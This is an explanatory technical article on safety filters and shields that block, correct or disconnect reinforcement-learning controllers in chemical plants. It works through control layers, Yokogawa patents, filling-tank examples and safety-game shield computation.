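# Safety filters for learned controllers in industrial plants: stopping or overriding a reinforcement-learning policy when a simulator predicts an abnormality

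## What separates a learned controller from the plant it runs?

A safety filter is software between an automatic controller and the machinery it operates. It checks each command before it takes effect, and can refuse the command, alter it or hand control to something else. Control engineers have become interested in these filters because of a newer kind of controller for refineries and chemical plants, called a learned policy, which a computer produces by trial and error on a simulation of the process. Nobody writes the policy's rules down, so engineers cannot inspect them line by line. The policy may run a process well for months and still respond badly to a combination of temperatures and flows that never came up in training. The filter uses a model of the plant to predict the effect of each command, and it intervenes when it predicts an abnormality.

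Plants had layers of control and protection long before machine learning, and a filter has to fit in among them.

### The layers a plant already has

The basic unit of plant control is the control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes a loop in which a sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with a target called the set point, and an actuator such as a valve or motor makes the correction. The usual algorithm is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which computes its command by adding terms for the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Each term is weighted by a tuned number, and a PID loop can hold a reactor at 90 °C using these three numbers without a model of the reactor.

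Above these loops sit slower ones. Himmel, Matschek and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*, lay out the usual hierarchy. At the top, an economic optimisation picks the most profitable operating point every few hours or days. A supervisory controller then steers the plant towards that point, and a regulatory layer, mostly PID, carries out its decisions within seconds. The supervisor is usually a model predictive controller (MPC). At every step an MPC starts from the latest measured state, x₀, and searches for the sequence of inputs u₀, u₁, … that minimises, leaving out the weights,

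Σ ( ‖xₗ − xₛ‖ + ‖uₗ₋₁ − uₛ‖ ), for l = 1 to N,

where xₛ and uₛ are the desired state and input and N is the horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead. A plant model supplies each predicted state xₗ from the one before. Every predicted state and input must stay inside stated limits, and the last state must land in a chosen end region. The controller applies only the first input, takes a new measurement and solves the whole problem again. The plant's limits therefore appear in an MPC as explicit lines of the problem, which an engineer can read and change.

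The control loops of a refinery or chemical plant run on a distributed control system (DCS), a network in which a central supervisory controller sends set points to local controllers around the site. Operators watch the system on screens and can change set points or take over by hand.

An alarm alerts an operator when a measurement drifts past a preset value, but operators are a limited safeguard. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, puts the chance that an operator fails to take the right action when called on at about 1 in 10 in a well-designed system, and at 1 in 100 at best. Alarms also arrive in floods that an operator cannot manage, and IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, gives more than ten in ten minutes as an example. There is less evidence on how quickly operators respond. A consultancy blog, The Petro Solutions' *Alarms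 with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, gives 10 to 15 minutes as the typical minimum that sites allow for a control-room response.

If nobody corrects the drift, automatic protection takes over. HSE distinguishes between trips and interlocks. A trip detects that a variable has passed a set point related to the safe operating limits and drives the equipment to a safe state, and it should not normally reset itself. An interlock prevents a control action that might start a hazard, such as opening one valve while another is open, and releases by itself when the condition clears. Engineers often use "interlock" for both, meaning any hard-wired or separately programmed logic that forces equipment to a safe position at a limit, and this section uses that broader sense. In hazardous processes, the most important of this logic belongs to the safety instrumented system, which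 has dedicated sensors, logic and valves and can shut the plant down. NIST notes that this system is often independent of the ordinary control system, so that a failure in one does not disable the other.

A deviation leads first to an alarm and then to a trip. If the trip fails or comes too late, the plant reaches an unsafe state. Engineers call the time available before that the process safety time. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade journal PTQ, splits it into the time to reach the trip and the time then left for the safety function to work.

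### What reinforcement learning puts in the controller's place

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, without being given the correct ones. At each step it receives a state s (for a plant, the current measurements), chooses an action a (a set point or a valve position) and gets a reward r, a number that scores the result. The reward might combine product made, energy used and distance from target. The policy is the function from states to actions, and training adjusts it to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is slightly below 1 and discounts later rewards.

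Learned controllers are attractive because they could do work that PID and MPC still leave to people. *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, describes two examples. In some refineries, which switch crude oils about every three days, an experienced operator spends half a day during each switch adjusting more than ten parameters at once. In a butadiene plant, weather disturbances kept part of the process under manual control. In both cases, engineers trained a controller by reinforcement learning on a simulator, and people decided whether to use its output. Some plants have gone further. For example, a learned policy runs a distillation column at the Japanese chemical maker ENEOS Materials.

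Trial and error on the real plant would be slow and expensive. Chemical processes respond more slowly than robots do, and Himmel and colleagues point out that experiments often mean stopping production. Old operating records can't replace these experiments because equipment fouls and ages and operating regimes change. The Liaison Council adds a problem more directly related to safety: real measurements rarely cover operation near the equipment's upper limits, because plants avoid it. A simulator can cover these conditions without risk, but the policy's behaviour near the limits then depends on the simulator's physics.

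A good average reward is weak evidence of safety. In an invented example, one policy receives a reward of 1.02 per step in ordinary running, but once in 100,000 steps it meets a rare state and takes a dangerous action that reduces its reward by 1,000. Its average is 1.01. A second policy receives 1.00 per step and never makes the mistake. Training to maximize average reward would select the first policy, which at one step a minute would cause a dangerous event about every ten weeks. The Liaison Council distinguishes "performance", which means doing well on average over the long term, with individual misjudgements acceptable, from "risk avoidance", which concerns the harm that a misjudgement can do.

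Raising the reward's penalty for a violation above 2,000 makes the second policy score higher. But someone has to choose that number, and the policy will still violate a limit when doing so gains more reward than the penalty removes. The penalty also has no effect if training seldom or never reaches the relevant state, or if the simulator gets the physics there wrong. After training, the penalty no longer applies, and the policy turns measurements into actions without the explicit limits that an MPC includes in every calculation.

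A runtime filter checks each action a policy proposes without changing the policy itself. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines an idealised filter as a function φ(s, a) of the plant's state and the proposed action. The definition relies on a safe set, which contains the states from which some available control can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely. From any state in this set, the filter outputs an action that keeps the plant in the set, whatever the policy proposes. It changes the proposed action only when that action would take the plant out of the set. This guarantee holds however poorly the policy was trained, but it requires exact knowledge of the safe set and the plant's response, which is never available in practice.

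Safety filters and reward penalties are easy to combine. *“Reinforcement Learning” Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Electronic Design, describes filters that modify or reject unsafe actions during learning while the reward penalises the policy for proposing them.

### Where the filter sits

A learned policy can act at several levels of the control hierarchy. It can retune the gains of a PID loop while the loop continues to control the valve, which Electronic Design calls one of the most practical industrial uses. It can replace the MPC and send set points to the DCS. It can also drive the actuators directly, which the magazine calls rarely acceptable where safety is critical. In each case, the filter belongs at the policy's output, before the DCS acts on it.

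The Liaison Council's scheme calls such a device an "external safety mechanism". It is software or hardware, in parallel or in series with the learned component, that limits or overwrites the component's undesired outputs. The council's examples are simple, such as stopping an output that falls outside a set range or conflicts with the judgement of another system. Most filters in the research literature use a forecast instead of a fixed range. The council distinguishes the external mechanism from interlocks and emergency shutdown, which must bring the equipment to a safe state whatever the learned component does. It also expects engineers to be able to assess the mechanism by established functional-safety methods, which is much easier for a range check than for a simulator.

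From the policy down to the last automatic defence, the layers look like this.

| Layer | What it works from | How fast it acts | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Current plant measurements | Once per control step | Propose set points, controller gains or valve positions |
| Safety filter | Measurements, the proposed action and a forecast of its effects | Within the same control step | Pass, block or correct the action; disconnect the policy |
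| DCS control loops | Measured values and set points | Milliseconds to minutes | Move valves and motors |
| Alarms and operators | Values past an alarm setting; the control-room screens | Minutes | Change set points, take manual control, order a shutdown |
| Safety instrumented system | Present values against fixed thresholds | Within the time left between trip and unsafe state | Force equipment to a safe position; shut the plant down |

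Of these layers, only the filter has both the policy's proposed action and a forecast of that action's effects. The DCS loops will carry out a bad set point because they are designed to follow set points.

### Why not rely on the interlock?

A good safety instrumented system works regardless of the controller, so it seems natural to let the learned policy act without restriction and rely on the interlock to catch failures.

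One problem is that an interlock can act too late, because it compares present values with thresholds, and a process can be within every threshold when it can no longer be saved. Soroush, Mohseni Ahooyi and colleagues, in *Model-Predictive Safety System for Predictive Detection of Operation Hazards*, simulated such a case in an industrial-scale reactor that makes acrylic resin at 90 °C, in a reaction that gives off a great deal of heat. The incoming monomer, the raw material, contained 0.5% of an inhibitor, which slows the reaction, so unreacted monomer built up. The reaction then accelerated as it used up the inhibitor. A conventional safety system tripped when the temperature reached 375 K (about 102 °C), some 34 minutes into the run. It cut the steam and the feeds and turned the cooling to maximum, but the temperature still went over its limit. A predictive system with a 15-minute horizon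 took the same measures after three and a half minutes, and the temperature stayed within bounds.

The comparison overstates the benefit of prediction. The conventional trip was set at the temperature limit itself, so it could not have acted before the limit was reached, whereas HSE asks for adequate margins between limits and trip settings. The conventional system also monitored only temperature and volume, while the predictive system was triggered by an additional constraint on the amount of inhibitor in the reactor. Some of the half-hour gained therefore came from monitoring a better variable. The simulation also assumed that the controller's model matched the reactor perfectly and that every state was measured. The case for prediction still holds, because in a runaway reaction heat can be released faster than the cooling can remove it even at its maximum, and a temperature reading gives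 no direct warning of when that will happen.

An interlock also provides less protection when the controller triggers it more often. HSE treats a safety system as working in low-demand mode if it has to act no more than once a year. If such a system fails one time in 100 when it is needed, and the control system calls on it once in ten years, an unprotected event happens about once in 1,000 years. If a learned policy calls on it every year, an unprotected event happens about once in 100 years, even though the safety system itself has not changed. HSE therefore expects designers to account for ordinary control failures that make the safety system act more often.

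An interlock can often respond only by closing a feed or halting a machine, and the effects can spread to other parts of the plant. PTQ describes a refinery project in which losing the steam supply could have set off a cascade of safety shutdowns elsewhere on the site. A shutdown is a drastic response to one bad set point, which a filter could reject while the plant keeps running normally.

The filter's job is to make interlock interventions rare, but the plant still needs the interlock. The filter and the policy usually read the same sensors, and if engineers trained the policy on the simulator that the filter uses for its forecasts, a single modelling error can affect both. *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) draws on an old rule of process safety, that a controller should not be its own final protection layer. On this view, an AI system may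 optimise but must not be able to change trip settings, suppress safety functions or bypass safeguards.

### Block, correct, stop, shut down

Suppose a learned policy commands a steam valve to open from 40% to 70%, and the simulator predicts that the vessel will overheat. Four responses are possible, and their drawbacks differ considerably.

*Blocking* means rejecting the command. The valve stays at 40%, or moves to the design's default setting, and the policy proposes a command again at the next step. This is close to HSE's narrow interlock, except that it is triggered by a forecast instead of a fixed condition. Blocking can still cause harm because a running process has no neutral setting. If the vessel is already heating up, 40% may also be too much.

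To *correct* is to replace the policy's command with a different one, typically the closest command that is safe according to the forecast. For example, the valve might be set to 52%. The policy stays connected, and most of its original command still takes effect.

*Stopping* a policy means disconnecting it. A PID loop, an MPC or an operator takes over, and the plant keeps producing. Blocking and correcting affect a single step, but a stop lasts until a person or an automatic system reconnects the policy. Meanwhile, the plant loses whatever advantage the policy had over the older controller, which may be a few per cent of energy or yield. NIST recommends a similar stepwise fallback for control systems under adverse conditions, from full automation to operation with more human involvement and then to manual control.

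A *plant shutdown* halts the process itself. The steam and feed valves close, the cooling valves open, and production ends until the operators restart the plant. The order normally comes from the safety instrumented system or an operator. It can come while the policy is connected, after the policy has been stopped, or in a plant that has no learned policy. The everyday phrase "shutting down the AI" can lead people to confuse a plant shutdown with stopping the policy. Stopping the policy by mistake may result in an afternoon of slightly worse control, while a mistaken plant shutdown halts production and requires a start-up, which the Liaison Council classes as an unsteady operation.

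## How does a controller that stops on a simulated abnormality work?

Yokogawa Electric, a Japanese maker of plant control systems, has patented a controller that stops its own learned policy when a simulation of the plant predicts an abnormality. The abstract of the European patent, *Control Apparatus, Control Method and Control Program* (EP 4057085, 2023), describes three units. A control unit uses the learned policy to convert the state of the equipment into an "operation amount", a command such as a valve position. A simulation unit predicts the state the equipment would be in after receiving that command. A stop unit ends the policy's control depending on the result of the simulation.

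The stop unit ends only "control of the control target by the control model", so something else has to take over. For example, if the policy has left an outlet valve too far closed, disconnecting the policy does not open the valve. The abstract does not specify what takes over. It also does not specify the test for an abnormality, beyond the stop unit acting on "a simulation result". That wording could cover both a limit on a predicted temperature and a score for how unusual the predicted state is.

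The US application, *Control Apparatus, Control Method and Recording Medium Having Recorded Thereon Control Program* (Kawahara, Kobuchi and colleagues, 2022), names five inventors. Patent Leaderboard's *Hiroaki Kanokogi*, a list of one inventor's patents, includes a December 2024 US patent with the same title and the same five inventors under Yokogawa Electric, which is the basis for linking the application to that company. Kanokogi also co-invented FKDPP, a learning algorithm that controlled a real chemical plant for 35 consecutive days, according to the Manufacturing Leadership Council's *Hiroaki Kanokogi, Ph.D*. Neither that run nor the patent shows that the stop unit has ever run in a plant. A patent examiner checks that a design is new, not obvious and described well enough for a specialist to build, but the applicant does not have to supply trial results.

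### One pass through the cycle

The patent's three units propose a command, simulate it and act on the result. A working controller needs a few more steps, and it repeats the whole cycle each time the policy acts, perhaps once a minute.

1. Read the state. The controller collects the current levels, temperatures and flows, and rejects readings that are out of date or physically impossible.
2. Align the simulator. The controller adjusts the simulated plant until it matches the measurements.
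3. Query the policy. The policy receives the measurements and proposes an action, which the controller does not yet send to the plant.
4. Simulate. Starting from the aligned state, the simulator applies the proposed action and predicts the plant's state up to the horizon.
5. Test. The controller compares the predicted states with the abnormality condition, such as a maximum level.
6. Pass or stop. If no predicted state meets the condition, the action goes to the plant. Otherwise the controller discards the action, disconnects the policy and transfers control to a backup controller or an operator.
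7. Log. The controller records the measurements, the proposed action, the forecast and the decision.

Aligning the simulator with the plant is hard because the simulator needs values that no sensor measures, such as the amount of dirt inside a heat exchanger. The usual method is to vary these hidden values until the simulated measurements match the real ones, then assume they are the plant's actual values. *T 2014/21 (Simulation accuracy/YOKOGAWA)* (2022), a European Patent Office appeal decision about another Yokogawa invention, describes a plant simulator with a parameter that changes with the operating status of the equipment. Its heat-exchanger example has one parameter for the heat transfer coefficient at a reference flow and another for how strongly the coefficient depends on flow.

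Suppose the heat-transfer coefficient follows a power law, U = U_ref (F/F_ref)^α, where F is the flow and α is 0.8. When the flow falls to half its reference value, the coefficient falls to 57% of its own. A simulator that kept the reference coefficient would overestimate it by about three quarters, and could forecast a safe temperature for a vessel that was about to overheat. A simulator can also match the measurements and still forecast wrongly, because a dirty exchanger and unusually warm cooling water can both explain a rising temperature but call for different forecasts.

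The simulator also has to be fast. If a forecast covers 12 minutes and must be ready within 10 seconds, the simulation must run at least 72 times faster than the plant. Detailed simulators of large plants may be too slow. One solution is to train a neural network to imitate the simulator. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control using Neural ODE Replicas of Dynamic Simulators* (Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka, 2023) proposes a control system for chemical plants that uses such replicas and is intended to quickly eliminate the effects of sudden disturbances. A replica adds its own errors to those of the simulator.

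Engineers can learn more from the log about passes than about stops, because after a pass they can compare the forecast with what the plant then did. A stop puts the plant under other control, so they can't observe whether the policy would have broken a limit. They can replay the episode in the simulator, but this isn't an independent check because the same model triggered the stop.

### A filling tank

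A small example shows how the horizon and the time needed for a handover interact. A tank has a cross-section of 2 m² and its level is 2.4 m. An alarm sounds at 2.8 m, and a trip closes the inlet at 3.0 m. Liquid flows in at 0.20 m³/min and the policy sets the outflow to 0.12 m³/min, so the level rises by

(0.20 − 0.12) / 2 = 0.04 m per minute.

If nothing changes, the level will reach the alarm in 10 minutes and the trip in 15.

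Suppose the filter stops the policy whenever the forecast reaches the alarm level. With a 12-minute horizon, the forecast is 2.4 + 12 × 0.04 = 2.88 m, so the filter stops the policy at once. With an 8-minute horizon, the forecast is 2.72 m, so the filter allows the action. It can still catch the fault later, because it makes a new forecast at every step. If the policy still proposes an outflow of 0.12 two minutes later, the level is 2.48 m, the 8-minute forecast is 2.80 m, and the filter stops the policy.

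The level keeps rising for a while after the policy is stopped. If the replacement needs 3 minutes to take effect, because the valve moves slowly or an operator has to act, the level rises another 0.12 m in that time. The last moment to stop the policy and still meet the trip limit is therefore when the level reaches 3.0 − 0.12 = 2.88 m, after 12 minutes. (The 12-minute forecast gave the same figure only because 12 and 3 add up to the 15 minutes before the trip.) Stopping at that moment leaves no margin, so if the level gauge reads 2 cm low, the stop comes half a minute late and the trip acts first.

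The table below assumes that the outflow stays at 0.12 until the replacement takes effect, and that the level then stops rising.

| Horizon | Forecast at the start | When the filter stops the policy | Level at the stop | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 2.88 m | Immediately | 2.40 m | 2.52 m |
| 8 minutes | 2.72 m | After 2 minutes | 2.48 m | 2.60 m |
| 3 minutes | 2.52 m | After 7 minutes | 2.68 m | 2.80 m |
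| None | 2.40 m | After 10 minutes | 2.80 m | 2.92 m |

At this rate of rise, all four versions avoid the trip. Even the version without a forecast does so, by stopping the policy when the measured level reaches the alarm, so the simulator is unnecessary.

The forecast becomes necessary when the tank fills faster. If the policy cuts the outflow to 0.04 m³/min, the level rises by 0.08 m per minute. The rule without a forecast still triggers at 2.80 m, but the level would climb another 0.24 m before the replacement takes effect, so the trip acts at 3.0 m. A 3-minute forecast reaches the alarm level when the measured level is 2.56 m, and the level again peaks at 2.80 m. A fixed threshold is safe only up to a certain rate of rise, here about 0.067 m per minute, whereas a forecast lowers the stopping point as the rate increases.

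The general relation is short. Let L be the limit in the test, r the rate of rise, H the horizon and d the delay before the replacement takes effect. If the filter stops the policy just as the forecast touches L, the highest level is

L + r(d − H).

When H is at least as long as d, the level never goes above L, however large r is. The forecast may first reach L just after a check, so H should also include the interval between checks. With a check every minute, H should be at least 4 minutes for this tank. This assumes that the level rises at a steady rate. If the inflow surges suddenly, the level may already be too high when the new rate first appears in the forecast.

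By this calculation, the 12-minute horizon is three times as long as necessary for this tank. It stops the policy 15 minutes before the trip, when the policy might still have corrected the level by itself.

### Does the policy keep acting inside the simulation?

The forecasts so far have held the outflow at 0.12 m³/min for the whole horizon. A real policy gets a new level reading every minute and can propose a different outflow. A closed-loop simulation includes this by feeding each predicted level back to the policy and applying the outflow it proposes next. In the patent's abstract, the simulation unit predicts the equipment's state when the control target receives the policy's output. This description fits both fixed-outflow and closed-loop simulations.

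Whether the simulator holds the policy's first action fixed (a constant-action forecast) or lets the policy update it at each step (a closed-loop forecast) can change the decision to stop. For example, a policy might set the outflow to 0.12 m³/min at a level of 2.4 m and add 0.04 m³/min for every further 10 cm. After one simulated minute the level is 2.44 m, so the policy raises the outflow to 0.136 m³/min, and the next minute's rise shrinks from 4 cm to 3.2 cm. The level approaches 2.60 m, where outflow equals inflow. After 12 minutes the closed-loop forecast is 2.59 m, well below the alarm, but the constant-action forecast is 2.88 m, which would cause a false stop.

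A shorter horizon would also have prevented it. With an 8-minute horizon, the constant-action forecast starts at 2.72 m and falls with each check because the real policy keeps opening the valve, so the filter never stops the policy. Holding the action constant does the most harm when the horizon is much longer than the time between the policy's decisions. Some processes need a long horizon, though. In the acrylic-resin reactor that Soroush and colleagues simulated, a forecast of a few minutes would have missed most of the half-hour build-up.

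Closed-loop simulation has its own weakness. Suppose the outlet valve sticks and passes 0.12 m³/min whatever the policy commands, while the valve in the simulator still works. At every check, the simulated policy opens the simulated valve and brings the level back towards 2.60 m. The forecast therefore shows no abnormality when the real level is 2.50 m, and at 2.70 m it shows the level about to fall. The filter stops the policy only when the measured level reaches 2.80 m, ten minutes after the start, which is no earlier than a plain alarm would have acted.

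The 12-minute constant-action filter would have stopped the policy at the outset, but only by luck, because its simulator had no stuck valve either and its forecast was just pessimistic. Comparing old forecasts with new measurements is a more dependable way to find the fault. Five minutes after the start, the real level is 2.60 m, more than 6 cm above the closed-loop forecast. A gap that large should be treated as evidence of a fault in the simulator, the valve or both.

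The closed-loop version can also be stricter than the constant-action version. Suppose training never covered levels of 2.5 m or more, and at such levels the policy closes the outlet completely. The level is now 2.45 m and the outflow is 0.18 m³/min, so the level is rising by only 1 cm a minute. The constant-action forecast for 12 minutes ahead is a harmless 2.57 m. In the closed-loop simulation, the level reaches 2.50 m after five minutes, the policy shuts the valve, and the level rises to 3.20 m by the end of the horizon. The closed-loop filter can therefore stop the policy five minutes before it makes the mistake. The constant-action filter would still reject the command to close the valve once the policy proposed it, but the replacement would take over five minutes later.

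A closed-loop forecast can reveal a policy's tendency to make mistakes as well as its ability to recover. It assumes that the real policy will receive the same inputs as the simulated one and that its commands will have the same effects. A biased sensor or a stuck valve breaks that assumption. Small errors can also grow, because each predicted state influences the next simulated action. If the policy chooses its actions partly at random, a single simulated run shows only one possible outcome, so the filter needs many runs.

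For a tank like this one, the constant-action forecast with a horizon of 4 to 8 minutes looks better for stopping the policy. The closed-loop forecast could run alongside it over a longer horizon and warn the operator without disconnecting the policy.

### Other uses of the same simulation

Three related patents use a forecast in different ways. The original Japanese applications for two of them, and for the controller that stops on a simulated abnormality, date from 3 to 10 March 2021.

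EP 4057084, the European Patent Office's *Control Apparatus, Control Method, and Control Program* (2023), has almost the same title but corrects the policy instead of stopping it. One unit predicts the equipment's future state, another adjusts the operation amount in response, and only the adjusted amount goes to the control target. Patent Leaderboard's list under Yokogawa Electric also includes the US version, *Control apparatus, control method, and recording medium having control program recorded thereon*, by Furukawa, Kanokogi and colleagues.

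In the tank, raising the outflow from 0.12 to 0.134 m³/min is enough to bring the 12-minute forecast just below the alarm level and avoid a handover. But a correction can cause problems elsewhere, such as overfilling a downstream vessel, so the controller should simulate the adjusted command as well. Frequent small corrections can also hide a worsening policy that someone would notice if the controller stopped it instead.

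The forecast in EP 4057084 may sometimes look further ahead than the next few minutes, since the European Patent Office lists the patent partly under G05B 23/0283, its code for predictive maintenance. A controller of this kind might therefore reduce the load on a pump that is wearing out over weeks.

EP 4053651, *Determination Apparatus, Determination Method, and Determination Program* (European Patent Office, 2024), describes an apparatus that evaluates the policy as a whole. The apparatus trains a control model on records of the equipment's state and past operation amounts, simulates the equipment under that model, and determines "whether control of the control target by the control model is possible". Because training comes first, this check would most naturally serve as an acceptance test before the model is connected to the plant, although the abstract does not specify the timing. The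 application has the same filing date as the stopping patent and a number only four lower, so the applicant is probably the same.

An acceptance test can safely try the new model near the plant's limits, but it can easily miss rare mistakes. If a policy errs once in 100,000 steps, as in the earlier example, a thousand simulated runs of 12 steps each have only about an 11% chance of including the mistake. Engineers can improve the odds by starting runs from unusual states, but only from those they think of. A plant could sensibly use a runtime filter as well, because the filter forecasts from whatever state the plant has actually reached, including states the engineers didn't think of.

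An older Yokogawa idea uses simulated danger even earlier, during training. Kanokogi and Takami (2018), in *Plant Control Device, Plant Control Method, and Recording Medium*, describe a device that registers simulated dangerous conditions and learns from them together with the plant's real operating conditions. However, this training does not check individual commands during operation.

EP 3904987, the European Patent Office's *Control Support Apparatus, Control Support Method, Control Support Program, Computer Readable Medium* (2023), describes an apparatus that first estimates from measurements whether equipment is already abnormal. It then simulates several candidate ways of controlling the equipment and estimates the future abnormality under each. Patent Leaderboard's *Hirotsugu Gotou* lists a US patent with a closely matching title under Yokogawa Electric.

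This is useful after a stop, when someone has to decide how to run the plant. Suppose the apparatus identifies a partial blockage that limits the tank's outflow to at most 0.10 m³/min. If the inflow stays at 0.20 m³/min, the level will rise from 2.4 m to the trip level in 12 minutes. Cutting the inflow to 0.12 gives the maintenance crew an hour before the trip, while cutting it to 0.10 holds the level steady unless the blockage worsens. An operator who expects a 40-minute repair could choose 0.12 to keep production slightly higher, but the level would reach the alarm just as the crew finishes.

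## How is a shield computed before the plant runs?

To build a shield, a computer goes through every state in a model of the plant before the plant starts and lists the actions that are safe in each one. At runtime, the filter looks up the current state and checks whether the proposed action is on that state's list. Most of the computation therefore happens before the plant runs, whereas Yokogawa's patented controller runs a new simulation whenever the policy proposes an action.

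A shield can also give a stronger guarantee than a forecast. Each forecast in the previous section followed one predicted future up to the horizon, while a shield in its strictest form accounts for every future the model allows, for as long as the plant runs. The technique comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves how a system will behave instead of testing it on examples.

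### A game against the worst case

Computing a shield requires a model of the plant and a safety rule. For each state and action, the model gives every state that could come next. It doesn't have to predict which one will, so it can describe an open valve as adding between 1 and 2 litres a second. The safety rule names the states the plant must never enter. It can also forbid sequences of events, such as a valve moving twice in quick succession.

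The computer treats the problem as a safety game between the controller and an opponent called the environment, which stands for everything the controller does not decide, such as disturbances and changes in demand. In each turn, the controller picks an action, and the environment picks the outcome from the range that the model allows. The controller wins if the plant never enters an unsafe state. A controller that can beat a hostile opponent can also handle real disturbances within that range, since they are not chosen to cause harm.

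The computer solves the game backwards. It starts by marking the unsafe states as lost. It then marks every state in which, whatever the controller does, the environment can respond with a move into a lost state. It repeats this step until a pass adds nothing new. The states that remain form the winning region, W, which is the largest set of safe states such that

for every state s in W, some action a has all its possible outcomes in W.

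The shield allows an action in state s if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region W. This region is the safe set described earlier, computed against the worst disturbances in the model. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review in Communications of the ACM, the computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the game. The computation can still be difficult because the game can be enormous.

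### A tank with seven levels

Suppose a tank's level runs from 0 (run dry) to 6 (overflowed). In each step, an open inlet valve raises the level by 1 or 2, and a closed one lowers it by 0 or 1. Whenever the valve moves, it must keep its new position for two steps to limit wear.

The level is 2, the valve is closed, and the policy proposes to open it. After one step the level will be 3 or 4, so a filter that checks only one step ahead allows the action. But the valve has to stay open for a second step, which can take the level from 4 to 6. After the first step no action can prevent that overflow, so the shield has to forbid opening the valve at level 2.

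The backward calculation finds this in two passes. A state consists of the level, the valve's position and whether the valve is still locked after a move, which makes 20 states with a safe level. The first pass marks three states as lost. In two, the valve has just opened and the level is 4 or 5, so the second open step can cause an overflow. In the third, the valve has just closed and the level is 1, so the tank can run dry. The second pass marks no more, because every other state has at least one action that avoids all three. Opening at level 2 can lead to one of the lost states, so it is not on the list.

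| Level | Allowed when the valve is closed and free to move | Allowed when the valve is open and free to move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | Stay open |
| 2 | Stay closed | Stay open |
| 3 | Stay closed | Stay open or close |
| 4 | Stay closed | Close |
| 5 | Stay closed | Close |

The shield leaves the policy a choice of actions in only one of these ten states. In the others, the shield effectively controls the tank, because the tank is so small relative to the flow.

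A larger tank leaves more room. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built a shield for a simulated hot-water tank of 100 litres. The open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, the outflow is 0 to 1, and the valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds. They wrote the safety rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, in which G means "always" and X means "at the next step". One part of the rule, G(level < 100), forbids an overflow. Another part,

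G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)),

requires a valve that has just opened to stay open for two more seconds.

The rule and the tank model together gave a game with 602 states, and a desktop computer produced the shield in less than a second. The shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres because, with no outflow, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second would raise the level from 93 to 99 litres, but from 94 to 100.

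The policy's task was to save energy in the tank's heater, whose consumption depended on the level. Neither the shield nor the policy was given this relationship. The shield required only a model of the level, and the policy learned to save energy by trial and error. Shielded and unshielded learners both found the best policy, but the shielded ones took much less time.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields are correct and interfere as little as possible, but both properties are relative to the model. If the real inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres a second, the shield blocks opening the valve at 94 litres even though it would be harmless. If the inflow can reach 3 litres a second, the tank can overflow even if the shield works as designed. The calculation counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, since the shield only has to work in plants that fit the model.

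### Before the policy or after it

A *pre-shield* gives the policy a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A *post-shield* checks the action the policy has chosen and replaces it only if it is unsafe. In the seven-level tank, with the valve closed at level 2, a pre-shield would offer only "stay closed", while a post-shield would change "open" to "stay closed".

A pre-shield and a post-shield give different results only when several safe actions remain. With a pre-shield, the policy picks the safe action it rates highest, whereas a post-shield selects the substitute, and a poor one can waste energy or product. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the policy submit a ranked list of actions so the post-shield can take the highest-ranked safe one.

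A pre-shield requires a policy that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Several common learning algorithms have versions that accept such a list, according to the review by Könighofer and colleagues. A post-shield works with any policy, including a finished one that the plant's engineers cannot modify, so it is easier to add to an existing controller.

Neither placement makes the policy do anything useful, because a safety rule only forbids unsafe behaviour. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) extended post-shields to rules that require something to happen eventually. In a plant, such a rule might require a batch to finish. An adjustable parameter sets how strongly the shield pushes the policy towards that goal, and the shield can adapt when an actuator fails during operation. They tested it on a simulated mobile robot.

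### Filling in the table by simulation

Simple arithmetic gives a tank's possible next levels. Other equipment combines continuous change, described by differential equations, with sudden switches, such as a pump turning on. Computing every possible next state of these hybrid systems exactly is very slow, and for some it is impossible.

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues used a simulator instead. They divided the range of each variable into small cells. They then simulated every action for one control period from evenly spaced starting points in each cell, recorded the cells where the runs ended, and solved the safety game on the resulting table.

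In one test, the controller had to keep a ball bouncing. With 3.6 million cells and 16 starting points in each, the sampling method produced a shield in 19 minutes. A conventional method, which calculates bounds on every possible outcome, took 41 hours. The sampling method does not prove that the shield is safe, because a run that starts between two sampled points may end in a cell that no sampled run reached. For this reason, a shield computed with larger cells and only four starting points in each let through an unsafe run.

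The study's closest case to a process plant is an industrial oil pump. The controller switches the pump on and off to keep the amount of oil in a storage vessel between two limits, while consumption follows a 20-second pattern with random variations. Computing the shield on a grid of 1.1 million cells took between 32 minutes and five and a half hours, depending on the number of starting points. Brorholt and colleagues tested their shields with a policy that acts at random, because a trained policy may rarely choose dangerous actions. They found no violations and calculated with 99% confidence that at least 99.9995% of runs are safe.

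This result is less reassuring for a pump that runs all year, because it does not rule out five failures in a million runs. If a run lasts two minutes, the period over which the study measures the pump's cost, that rate would mean about one failure every nine months of operation. The tests also used the same model as the shield, so they don't show how a real pump would behave.

Brorholt and colleagues also compared pre-shielding with post-shielding in a simulated cruise control, where a car has to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. The pre-shielded policy had an average cost of 6,912, which was 39% lower than the 11,371 for a post-shield that picked at random among the safe actions. A post-shield optimised to choose low-cost actions reduced the cost only to 10,768, and it intervened 29% more often than the random one.

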